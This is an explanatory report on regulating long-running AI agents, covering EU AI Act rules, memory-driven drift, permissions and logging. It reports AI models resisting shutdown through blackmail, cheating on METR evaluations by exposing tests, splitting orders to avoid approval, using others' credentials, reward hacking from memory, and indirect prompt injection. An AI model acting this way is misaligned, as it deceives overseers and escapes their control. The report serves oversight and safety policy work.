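Project Vend, the office shop that Claude ran for Anthropic, illustrates what a short test can miss. Its losses built up over a month, and Claude's behaviour became stranger as the experiment went on. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact Anthropic's security team when someone pointed out that it was a computer program.

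Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", and the shop in its own offices did much better. The same system then ran in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the vending machine. A success rate from Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to its performance at the newspaper, where different staff were very willing to see what they could get out of the machine.

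Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, simulates much the same job. The agent does simple tasks, such as ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, over a run that can exceed 20 million tokens. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and few recovered. The failures did not cluster around the point at which the model ran out of room for earlier text, so lack of memory probably doesn't explain them. An average profit would hide these failures, so a buyer would also want to know about the worst runs.

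Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must also state the accuracy level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this well suited to an image recognition system, whose outputs testers can compare with known answers. It is much less suited to an agent that allocates limited housing assistance, which may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, because there may be no single correct decision.

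An accuracy figure can mislead even where every step has a right answer. A provider could truthfully state that its agent performs 99% of individual actions correctly, yet the agent could still fail most 100-step tasks. Measuring consistency doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that fails 63% of long tasks every month is perfectly consistent. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, assessors usually measure consistency as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time, so it has the same weaknesses as those measures.

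Robustness comes closest to what long tasks need, because it concerns whether behaviour stays stable as conditions change. But the Act mostly treats it as resistance to technical faults, to be achieved through backup systems and fail-safe plans. Those would probably not have saved the shop at the newspaper, where the ordering system worked but the orders made no sense. Article 9 fits agents better because it requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. However, it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this includes harm from unforeseen interactions. Deployers, who choose the agent's permissions and how long it works alone, mainly have to monitor it and keep logs.

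Article 15 of the Act doesn't require a particular accuracy measure, so a provider could report how often the agent completes whole tasks of different lengths, how bad its worst failures were, and how often a person stepped in during the tests. Technical standards could require these figures, and the delay to the high-risk duties leaves time to add that requirement. Without it, a provider can comply by reporting a number that is almost useless for judging how the agent would perform over a month's work.

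The Code of Practice does better on this point, since its tests cover models that work with tools over many steps. A provider might have to give an agent a long, complex job and change the conditions along the way. Gardhouse and colleagues think such a test is well suited to finding unexpected failures. They are less hopeful about fixing them, because a provider can block a particular harmful request more easily than a questionable strategy that an agent adopts gradually.

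### Subgoals that nobody specified

An agent can also complete every step correctly and reach its goal in a way that nobody wanted. Suppose a construction firm tells its agent to get steel delivered by the first of the month. Orders above $10,000 need a manager's approval, which takes a week. Because of that wait, a single $27,000 order has a 60% chance of arriving on time. Three $9,000 orders, which need no approval, have a 95% chance. If the agent ranks plans only by the chance of timely delivery, it will choose the three small orders.

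The agent made avoiding the manager a subgoal, without being told to, because it made delivery more likely. An agent can arrive at such a subgoal without hostility or a wish for power. Some subgoals are useful for almost any goal: getting more time, more money and wider access to systems, and not being switched off before the work is done. They become more attractive as plans get longer. An agent gains little from an administrator's password if it has one order to place, but may save a lot of time with it if it has a hundred.

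Anthropic's 2025 experiment on agentic misalignment is a well-known extreme case. In a simulated company, Claude read in emails that managers planned to shut it down, concluded that this would stop it from pursuing its goal, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. The experimenters had constructed the situation, so the result can't be used to estimate how often agents would do this in a real office.

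Tests on ordinary software tasks have found a milder form of the same behaviour. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these runs. Scoring only the final answer would count them as successes and overestimate what the agent can do without cheating.

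Writing the missing condition into the goal, as in "get the steel by the first of the month *and do not split orders*", closes only the loopholes that people think of. A better planner considers more plans, including more that nobody has thought to exclude, so the list of conditions tends to grow with the agent's ability. Limits outside the agent are more reliable. For example, purchasing software that adds up all orders to the same supplier over a month would catch the split orders whatever the agent had planned.

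### The case against building advanced long-term planners

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that governments should not allow anyone to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes these as agents that could plan over long periods far more effectively than people. It quotes Cohen and colleagues' warning that such an agent would "take humans out of the loop, if it has the opportunity", because people might otherwise interfere with its goal.

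The argument for a ban rather than strict testing is that no test can be both safe and informative, however much money or time testers have. In a safe test, the agent has no real chance to escape control. A capable agent might recognise this and behave well, so passing is weak evidence of how it would behave outside the test. A realistic test gives the agent a real chance to escape, and the harm may be irreversible if it does.

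Testers have so far caught misbehaviour such as Sol's cheating and Claude's blackmail in artificial settings, without serious harm, and developers can use such findings to improve the next model. But this evidence comes from agents that misbehaved where testers could see them, while Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents good enough to avoid that. Astra's frequent remarks about being tested make it plausible that agents recognise tests, though this falls far short of systematically hiding bad intentions during them.

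Another reply is that developers don't have to rely on test results alone. They can also read traces, study a model's internal workings, release an agent to a few users first and limit what it can reach. These measures can resolve the dilemma if at least one of them stays reliable as the agent improves. Traces are doubtful because they have recently become less informative. A small action space like AlphaGo's is more promising, but it protects people only while it stays small, and companies buy agents largely because they can do many things.

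The hardest problem for the proposal is deciding which agents it covers. Cohen and colleagues would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developers used enough resources that it could have the dangerous abilities, and Osogami notes that training computation is the only specific criterion they suggest. A limit on training computation would have the same gap as the EU's training threshold and would also cover large models that nobody uses for long plans. Time horizons, which seem like a natural alternative, become unreliable in the very range that would matter.

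The dilemma is a convincing warning about how much a passed test can prove, but a weaker case for banning today's agents. Agents that can finish a week's programming but can't design a useful test for METR are not yet far better planners than people. Still, a regulator who waits for clear proof that an agent has reached that level may never get it, because by the argument's logic such an agent could look safe. That favours setting limits in advance, at a level where tests are still informative.

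### Regulating by how long an agent works alone

Osogami proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. Osogami argues that counting computation during use would not be enough, partly because an agent can store its results and reuse them later, and several agents can share the work.

Developers would first remove inherently dangerous actions from the agent's action space, then collect evidence about short sequences of the remaining actions. If all sequences of up to T − 1 actions proved very low-risk, the regulator would accept sequences of T actions as low-risk and let the agent take T actions before it must consult a person. The limit could rise again as evidence about those sequences accumulated. Osogami would let regulators count only actions with effects outside the agent,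 such as a call to another system, and ignore internal reasoning.

A developer would submit for approval the agent's action space, the proposed limit with an explanation of how to count actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Limits would vary by kind of agent, so an agent that controls physical devices might get a much lower limit than one that drafts reports.

The limit is attractive because actions are easy to observe. A regulator doesn't have to measure intelligence, interpret a model's internal reasoning or predict every way the world could go wrong. Osogami's main concern is extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, but the limit would be useful even to people who find talk of extinction overblown, because errors have more room to build up when checkpoints are far apart, as in the earlier arithmetic.

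The rule requires evidence that is much harder to obtain than it may seem. An agent that can choose among 20 actions has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten actions, and no trial can cover more than a tiny share of them. Osogami suggests that regulators can compare new sequences with similar ones that have proved safe, using length as the simplest measure of similarity. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, which tend to appear gradually, but less reassuring for deliberate deception. Osogami warns that an agent might act harmlessly until a set date. Such an agent would pass every test of shorter sequences and so be allowed to run longer ones, in which it could cause harm.

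The number of actions is also only a rough guide to danger. An agent could take a thousand actions to sort a photo collection and one to delete it. Osogami concedes that length is not a direct measure of risk, but argues that longer sequences generally allow more outcomes, including more dangerous ones. The limit therefore depends on the other half of the proposal, choosing the permitted actions carefully. It also depends on how regulators count actions. If an agent writes a script that changes 500 files and runs it with one command, a regulator could count one action or 500, and developers would have an incentive to prefer the lower count.

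A limit on actions looks easier to enforce for one agent than for several. Osogami suggests that an agent could track its own actions and stop at the limit, perhaps because its objective includes stopping. As with checkpoints, it would be safer for the surrounding software to do this, and a programmer could add a counter to most agents in an hour. When several agents pass work to each other, each may stay below its own cap while their combined actions exceed the limit. Osogami would count their actions together, but has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

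The proposal would slow the spread of more autonomous agents, as Osogami intends. The drawback would be greatest for long, low-risk jobs, where frequent stops cancel much of the benefit of having an agent. Companies would probably respond by making the stops as quick as possible. If the limit is 100 actions and an employee always clicks "continue", an agent can still take 10,000 actions with about a hundred clicks.

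## Learning in context and from memory: agents that change after approval

Limits on how long an agent may work alone, like all test results, depend on the agent staying as it was when someone approved it. Many agents change after approval because they read new material, keep notes, write themselves instructions and receive new models, each of which can affect what they do. Testing before release fails as a safeguard because the agent in use a month later may no longer be the system that was tested.

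### Four ways an agent can change

The quickest change is in-context learning, in which what the model has just read alters its behaviour but not its weights. If an agent reads three invoices that put the day before the month, it will probably write the fourth the same way. The effect lasts as long as the text stays in the model's context (the material it reads at each step), and on a long task that may be days. A provider can trace the cause afterwards only if someone kept the full text, and a regulator would normally have to ask for it.

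Persistent memory is stored information that an agent carries from one session to the next. According to *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a joint note by France's data protection authority (CNIL) and its advisory council on AI (CIANum), context disappears when a task ends, but memory remains, and either the user or the system can add to it. An agent might note that a customer prefers phone calls and retrieve the note six months later. Such notes are often plain text that anyone with access can read. But a provider with 10,000 customers won't read all their notes, and may not have the right to.

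An agent can also save skills and instructions. After working out how to file an expense claim in a company's software, it may write down the procedure or turn it into a script. Some agents can edit the standing instructions that define their role. These changes last until someone deletes or replaces them. A saved script is easier to check than a note because a tester can run it, but nobody can tell what changed unless the deployer keeps the old versions.

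Updates to the weights change the model itself. Usually the provider trains a new version and moves customers to it, and the change lasts until the next version. The provider knows when this happens and can tell a regulator, while a deployer may see a new version number or nothing. Nobody can tell what an update does by reading the weights, so the provider has to test the model to find out. Notes and skills are easier to read, but they accumulate on customers' systems, where the provider may never see them.

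### The tested system and the system in use

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe an agent with memory in one line:

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the task, M(x) is the set of notes the agent retrieves for it, π_θ is the model with weights θ, and y is what the agent does. A test before release might use an empty memory or one filled with the provider's own examples. After a month in use, θ is the same, but the memory may hold a thousand notes that no tester has seen.

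The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's overall approach tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use.

The hospital's purchasing agent now remembers suppliers and adjusts its own ordering rules. In March, a road closure delays a delivery of gloves by two days. The agent records the supplier as unreliable and writes a rule to order from a more expensive competitor. It never collects the evidence that would correct this record, because it no longer orders from the first supplier. Another hospital bought the same agent in the same week but had no road closure, and its agent still uses the cheaper supplier.

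A test of the agent at one hospital now reveals little about how it handles purchasing at the other. A provider with 1,000 such customers has, in effect, 1,000 slightly different systems on the market under one name and one approval. Attackers can also plant false information in an agent's memory and so influence many later tasks.

### What happens as experience builds up

Zhao and colleagues tested whether harmless experience can make an agent less safe. They used seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the weights fixed. The agents first did ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household. Software condensed each task into a short note, and the agents later received the three most relevant notes at each step. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured the share they carried out.

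In one version of the experiment, the memory stopped growing before the safety tests. The share of harmful tasks completed rose in all 21 comparisons across seven models and three sets of tests. On a set of browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude. In the household tests, Claude's share rose from 30.1% to 39%.

In another version, the memory kept growing, and the researchers repeated the safety tests every 20 steps. Unsafe behaviour increased sharply at first and then levelled off, but no model returned to its initial level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further.

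Notes make the input longer, and long inputs alone can affect a model. To rule this out, the researchers removed the notes and added harmless detail to the instructions until the input was just as long. On the browser tasks, Zhao and colleagues measured these shares of harmful tasks completed:

| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
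| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length made little difference, so the content of the notes was probably responsible. The researchers read the cases where notes had made a safe response unsafe. Most involved notes that explained how to complete a task, such as opening a container and placing an object in it. The notes contained nothing about when to refuse a task. When GPT-4o received more notes at a time, its behaviour got worse.

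Some of the decline reflects greater competence more than reduced caution. In the household tests, 39% of Claude's newly unsafe responses came from notes that had corrected the format of its commands, which let it finish harmful tasks it had previously failed to complete. A test that counts only completed harmful tasks can't distinguish between these two causes, although a deployer would have reason to worry about both.

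The obvious remedy, letting agents remember their refusals too, reduced unsafe behaviour but also led them to refuse harmless requests. The models in the experiment were much less capable than those of late 2026, but even Claude, the safest of the seven on the browser tasks, became less safe along with the others.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes deployment-time reward hacking, a problem closer to everyday work. An agent with a record of past successes and failures can learn to pursue whatever earned a good score, even when it doesn't help the user. For example, an agent whose notes show that refunds earn top ratings might start offering refunds to customers who only asked a question. None of the models tested behaved unsafely without memory. The paper also found that particular incidents in an agent's experience could trigger the problem, so an agent may change abruptly between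 two scheduled tests.

### What testing has to become

Deployers therefore have to repeat tests on a schedule and after certain changes. Zhao and colleagues found a sharp early rise, which is a reason to test often in the first weeks. A new model version, a new saved skill, a serious complaint or another hundred notes could each trigger an extra test. Because long tests are expensive, most repeats will have to be short, and deployers can reserve the full set for larger changes.

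Testers should compare an agent with the approved version as well as with the previous one. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which compliance with safety rules falls by 1% at each update. After 50 updates, about 40% of it is gone, since 0.99^50 is about 0.6. A tester who compares each version only with the previous one sees a 1% drop every time and may pass them all. If the limit is instead a 5% drop from the approved version, the agent fails at the sixth update. The experiments suggest that real decline may be less steady, but comparing with the approved version also detects sudden drops.

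For these comparisons, a tester needs about 700 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful behaviour from 17% to 23% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same cases for both versions can reduce that number. A deployer that runs 50 cases each week will catch a very large increase but probably miss one of this size.

To compare versions, the deployer needs snapshots, which are dated copies of the agent's memory, skills and instructions, along with the model version and settings. An investigator can use a snapshot to reconstruct the agent that made a disputed decision. A tester can run the same tasks on the agent with and without its memory, which helps show whether memory caused a change. Testers should run these tests on a copy of the agent and delete it afterward. Otherwise the agent may remember the test, and the next result will partly measure its memory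 of it.

If the agent fails, the deployer can reset it to an earlier snapshot. If a single bad note caused the failure, the deployer can instead find it by removing half the notes, testing again and repeatedly halving the group that contains the fault, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand notes. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the harm came from many individually harmless notes together, so there may be no single bad note to remove, and the deployer then has to give up some useful learning. A reset also doesn't undo orders the agent has already placed.

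It isn't obvious who should do this work, because the provider has the test cases and the approved version, while the deployer has the memory. The provider could supply a test kit that runs on the deployer's system and returns only the scores. It could also examine a random sample of copies. If a problem affects one copy in ten, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one affected copy, but it would usually miss a problem at a single customer.

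### The EU AI Act: when a change makes a new system

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, the law treats the modified system as new and requires a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company takes on the provider's duties.

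According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, there is an exception for systems that keep learning. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. Both the rule and the exception concern the whole system, so an agent's notes can matter even when the model stays the same. CERRE gives the example of a personnel department that adjusts the scoring in a hiring tool and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, which may change the tool's risks even though its code and training data stay the same.

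An agent that rewrites its own instructions could have a similar effect without anyone deciding to make the change. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks for guidance on who would be responsible. In June 2026, the Commission was still drafting its guidelines on substantial modification.

If a provider could simply write in its first assessment that its agent "will adapt to each customer," the exception would cover almost any change. CERRE says that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, so a provider that wants to rely on the exception should have to state those limits and test the agent at them.

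Even a planned change to one system can cause problems in other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system predicts the risk of surgery and another uses the prediction to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the predictions more accurate for elderly patients. But it also slightly changes what the risk scores mean, so the alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system hasn't changed.

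Article 15 of the Act also addresses feedback loops, a cause of drift in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate these loops or reduce the risk of them as far as possible. The note about the late glove delivery created such a loop because it changed the orders, which determined what the agent could learn next. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release, and the recitals on artificialintelligenceact.eu give systems that continue to "learn" as one reason.

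The 2026 amendments to the Act may let some changing agents avoid these duties for years. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties start to apply need to comply only if their design changes significantly. A hiring agent first sold in November 2027 could accumulate years of notes without any obvious change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

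### Medical software: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for future changes along with the product, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled software two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. As long as the manufacturer keeps to the plan, it doesn't need a new submission for each change.

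Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners. The company could release a new version under the plan only if that version found at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than the approved version.

This is more demanding than the AI Act's exception, because the manufacturer must decide in advance how to show that a change is acceptable. It is also difficult to write such a plan for an agent, because the FDA expects planned changes to be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate, and nobody can validate a free-text note before the agent writes it. A plan would be more practical for an agent with a structured memory. If a purchasing agent could store only a delivery time between one and 30 days and a reliability score for each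 supplier, its developer could test the extreme values before release.

### Machinery: limits on what a machine may learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It limits what machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" may learn. Manufacturers must assess the foreseeable hazards of the machine's intended evolution. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine generates while learning.

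The machine must also be correctable at all times, and it must be able to record data on its software's safety-related decisions and keep them for one year. Stricter assessment procedures, involving an independent body, apply when self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person near a blade.

The Regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model with fixed weights. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that most deployed systems no longer change their parameters after training. It reports an interpretation that considers what the system can do as well as when it learns. Under that interpretation, there is a good case that an agent that changes through its notes is self-evolving, but a manufacturer could plausibly argue the opposite.

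The 2026 amendments didn't change this wording, but they stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements, which include Article 15 and therefore its rule on feedback loops. The Commission doesn't have to carry over the Act's rule on substantial modification.

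Machinery law has its own, narrower definition. An unplanned change counts only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and therefore requires certain new protective measures, such as guards. A robot arm that learns to swing wider might meet this test, but one that learns to throw away good parts would not, because the harm is only financial.

The amendments also introduced codes for the kinds of AI that an assessment body is competent to examine. Machine-learning systems that learn from their environment have one code, while agentic AI falls under a separate code for emerging technologies. An assessment body that qualifies for the machine-learning code is therefore not necessarily allowed to assess agents.

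### Which rule fits an agent that changes every day

An agent that ranks job applicants might add to its notes every day while its weights stay the same. Hiring is one of the AI Act's high-risk areas, so the rule on substantial modification will apply from December 2027, subject to the transitional rule for older systems. The provider can't feasibly carry out a new conformity assessment every day, so in practice it will have to rely on the exception for planned learning, and the agent's safety will depend on what the plan contains.

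The other two laws don't cover the hiring agent, since it is neither a medical device nor a machine, but a good plan could borrow from them. Based on machinery law, the plan could set some rules that learning must not change and keep them outside the memory that the agent can edit. These might include a ban on storing an applicant's age or health and a rule that a recruiter sees every rejection. Based on the FDA's approach, the plan could also include a fixed set of test applications, a minimum score and a commitment to restore an earlier version if the agent scores below it. The Commission could ask for both in its guidelines without changing the Act.

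Fixed limits are not enough, because an agent can get worse while staying inside them. The purchasing agent that switched to a more expensive supplier broke no rule. It also probably falls outside the high-risk category, and if so, there is no conformity assessment to compare its behavior with. For agents like this one, the hospital would have to require repeat tests and resets in its contract with the provider.

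### What an agent remembers about people

Data protection law applies to an agent's memory of people, including temporary context, whether or not the system is high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers face duties under the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act at the same time. Spain's data protection authority warns that both working memory and long-term memory may contain personal data, according to JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*.

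The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. An agent's memory makes such reuse easy. Suppose an assistant notes from a manager's email that an employee has hospital appointments on Thursdays, so that it can schedule meetings around them. When the manager later asks who could lead an urgent project, the assistant retrieves the same note. The employee may be passed over because of health information that the manager never saw on the screen.

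CNIL and CIANum recommend giving each agent its own memory, with no automatic access to other agents' memories, and separating sessions by purpose. They also suggest limiting the size of each memory and letting entries expire or be replaced by newer ones. These measures could reduce drift too, since outdated notes would disappear and the agent would have fewer notes to retrieve. However, the agent would sometimes forget things its users wanted it to remember.

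People also have rights to see, correct and erase data about themselves. In the French note's example, a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent but can't easily confirm that the agent's memory no longer contains it. When several agents and outside services are involved, a person may not know who collected the information, where it went or which organisation to ask. CNIL and CIANum therefore want users to be able to see, for each task, which personal data the system used, which agents and services took part, and what they exchanged.

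Erasure is even harder when an agent draws conclusions from its notes. If the assistant has concluded from a note about hospital appointments that the employee shouldn't get urgent work, deleting the note leaves the conclusion in place. To erase the conclusion too, the software has to record which notes it came from. Few people would ask for a conclusion to be erased, because few would know it exists.

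Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* page explains that the French note is exploratory and doesn't set definitive requirements. The UK's Information Commission, the successor to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has similar concerns. The ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI warned that organisations might define their purposes too broadly to allow open-ended tasks, and that agents might process more personal information than they need. A purpose such as "helping staff with their work" would let an agent keep almost any note, so a purpose limit is useful only if it is narrow enough to exclude some notes.

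Deletion can also conflict with the snapshots that testing requires. A deployer that keeps a snapshot for a year keeps every note in it, including those that people have since asked it to erase. Machinery law offers a partial model. It lets manufacturers use the one-year safety records only to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers could similarly restrict the use of snapshots, set an expiry date and replace names with codes. They would also have to remove erased notes from a snapshot before using it for a reset, or the reset would restore those notes to the agent's memory.

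## Acting in digital systems: permissions, records and actions that cannot be undone

When an agent can change other software, reading its output no longer works as a safeguard, because the change may be permanent by the time anyone reads about it. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier version doesn't bring back a file it has deleted or recall an email it has sent. Whoever runs the agent has to limit what it can access, record what it does, and have a way to stop it and repair the damage.

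### From request to effect

Suppose an IT manager asks an agent to close the account of an employee who left last week:

1. The model writes a tool call that names a function, such as "delete account", and gives the employee's number as input.
2. The surrounding software checks the format. It rejects a call with no number, but it can't tell whether the number belongs to the right person.
3. The software checks whether this agent may delete accounts. It can also hold the call at a checkpoint until the manager approves it.
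4. The software attaches a credential, such as a password or digital key, and sends the request to the company's account system.
5. The account system checks the credential and deletes the account.
6. Other systems react. The email system schedules the mailbox for erasure, and payroll drops the employee from the next pay run.
7. The account system returns a short confirmation, which the model reads before it writes the next step.

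If the model copies the wrong number, the call still passes every automatic check, because it is well formed and the agent has permission. The manager might notice the error, but only if the approval screen shows a name as well as a number. Once the account system has acted, the company can only repair the damage, and the agent probably won't detect it, because the confirmation doesn't mention payroll.

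### Reach and reversibility

How much harm a wrong call can do depends on where it takes effect, whether it only reads or also writes, and whether anyone can undo it:

| Where the agent acts | Reading | Writing | Undoing a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | Opens a sample file | Deletes all the sample files | Start a fresh copy of the environment |
| Internal systems | Looks up a customer | Changes the customer's address | Restore the old address and correct whatever used the new one |
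| Open internet | Opens a web page | Sends an email or publishes a file | Often impossible, because other people have copies |

Read access is usually safer than write access, but it can still cause harm. An agent that has read a salary list can repeat it in a later message, and no one can undo that disclosure. Opening a web page also sends a request to someone else's server, and that request can carry information out of the company.

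Some actions can also be undone only for a limited time. If an email system holds each message for a minute before sending it, the sender can cancel it only during that minute. Companies can use delays like this to make more actions reversible, then require human approval only for those that still cannot be undone. This keeps the number of approval requests low enough for people to read each one closely.

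The hospital's purchasing agent can now change stock records. It finds two entries that seem to be for the same syringe, adds their quantities together and deletes one, but the syringes have needles of different sizes. The database keeps old versions, so a clerk can restore the deleted entry in a minute. By then a ward has put off ordering the smaller needles, and it still won't have them when the entry is restored.

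### Agents that use a whole computer

A list of approved tools works when each tool does one thing. An agent that can look up invoices but has no tool for paying them can't pay one. A computer use agent has only a few general tools, which let it look at the screen, move the pointer, click and type. Its owner has to approve all of them or the agent can't work at all. An identical tool call, such as a click at the same point on the screen, might open a report at one moment and confirm a deletion the next.

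An agent that can run its own code poses the same problem, since it can write a tool that nobody gave it. Blocking certain programs or websites helps a little, but an agent with a browser and a logged-in email account can still reset passwords, accept contracts and write to anyone.

The limits therefore have to be in things the agent can't change by clicking, such as the account it uses, the files that account can open and the networks it can reach. Software can also inspect the screen before each click, but it can misjudge what the click will do, just as the agent can.

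### Least privilege and a separate identity for each agent

Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that each user or program should have only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. If an agent that answers questions about invoices can't change bank details, no mistake or trick can make it redirect a payment through that system. This protection is one of the best available because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

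Limiting an agent's permissions works least well for the broad tasks that make agents attractive. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out my inbox" has to let it read, send and delete messages. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be risky together. For example, an agent that can both read salaries and send email could leak the salaries. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs, and few companies will check them all. People also tend to grant access when a task needs it and forget to remove it later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company set out to reduce standing privileges after its 2026 incidents. An account holds these privileges whether or not it is using them.

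Many agents run under an employee's account, so they have all of that employee's access, and the records show the employee's name beside everything they do. If an agent has its own identity, the company can give it narrower permissions and revoke them without locking the employee out.

A separate identity can create a different problem if the agent has more access than the people it works for. A junior employee could ask it for the salary list and get a file they may not open themselves. The software should therefore allow an action only if the agent, the person it is acting for and the current task all permit it:

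allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. This works only if the agent uses the credentials it was given, and in several of the 2026 incidents, models found and used other people's credentials. Who is liable to outsiders is a separate legal question.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing login and access standards to agents. It asked for comments on how to identify an agent, how a person should delegate authority to it and how to trace its actions. The paper imposes no duties, but NIST's standards often become part of contracts and government purchasing.

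### How outside text can steer an agent

A language model reads its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text, whereas ordinary database software keeps commands and data separate. If an agent is summarising customers' emails and one email tells AI assistants to forward the customer list, the model may treat that sentence as part of its instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking. An outsider can attempt it without access to the company's systems by leaving text where the agent will read it, such as in a product review or a shared document.

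Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and filters catch many of them, but neither method guarantees protection. Good results against known attacks can also mislead. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), NIST's AI institute reported that the strongest existing attack on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Much better models have since replaced that one, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the gap is still a reason to test agents against attackers who adapt. In January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers for advice on securing agents, including against hijacking.

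Companies can also limit what a successful attack achieves. A hijacked agent can leak private data only if it can read an outsider's text, access the data and send it out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the leak. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails could draft replies for a person to send, although this saves less time than letting the agent send them.

### Action logs

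An action log should record each tool call with its time, inputs and result, the agent that made it, the person the agent was working for and the model version. When an agent changes a record, the log should also keep the old value so that people can undo mistakes as well as find them. Logs for computer use agents should include screenshots, because a list of clicks is almost useless without them.

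Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and supervise its operation. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for certain biometric systems, so two other agents could keep very different records and both comply. Standards could specify the contents before the high-risk duties start to apply.

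Logs can help prevent harm only if someone reads them in time. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own security tests and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in records the first search had missed. That break-in had happened in January, so the evidence had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity.

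Monitors that read logs as they arrive can act sooner, but they have to check whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model internally saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and restored it after adding monitoring of the entire sequence of actions. Logs should also be stored on a system that the agent can't write to, since an agent with administrator access could otherwise change them.

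### Isolation, undo and shut-off

Isolation means running an agent on a separate virtual computer, often called a sandbox, that can't reach other systems. It limits the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted. But a fully isolated agent can do little work, so people add connections, and each one gives the agent a possible way out of the sandbox. Someone also has to set up the isolation correctly and keep checking that it works.

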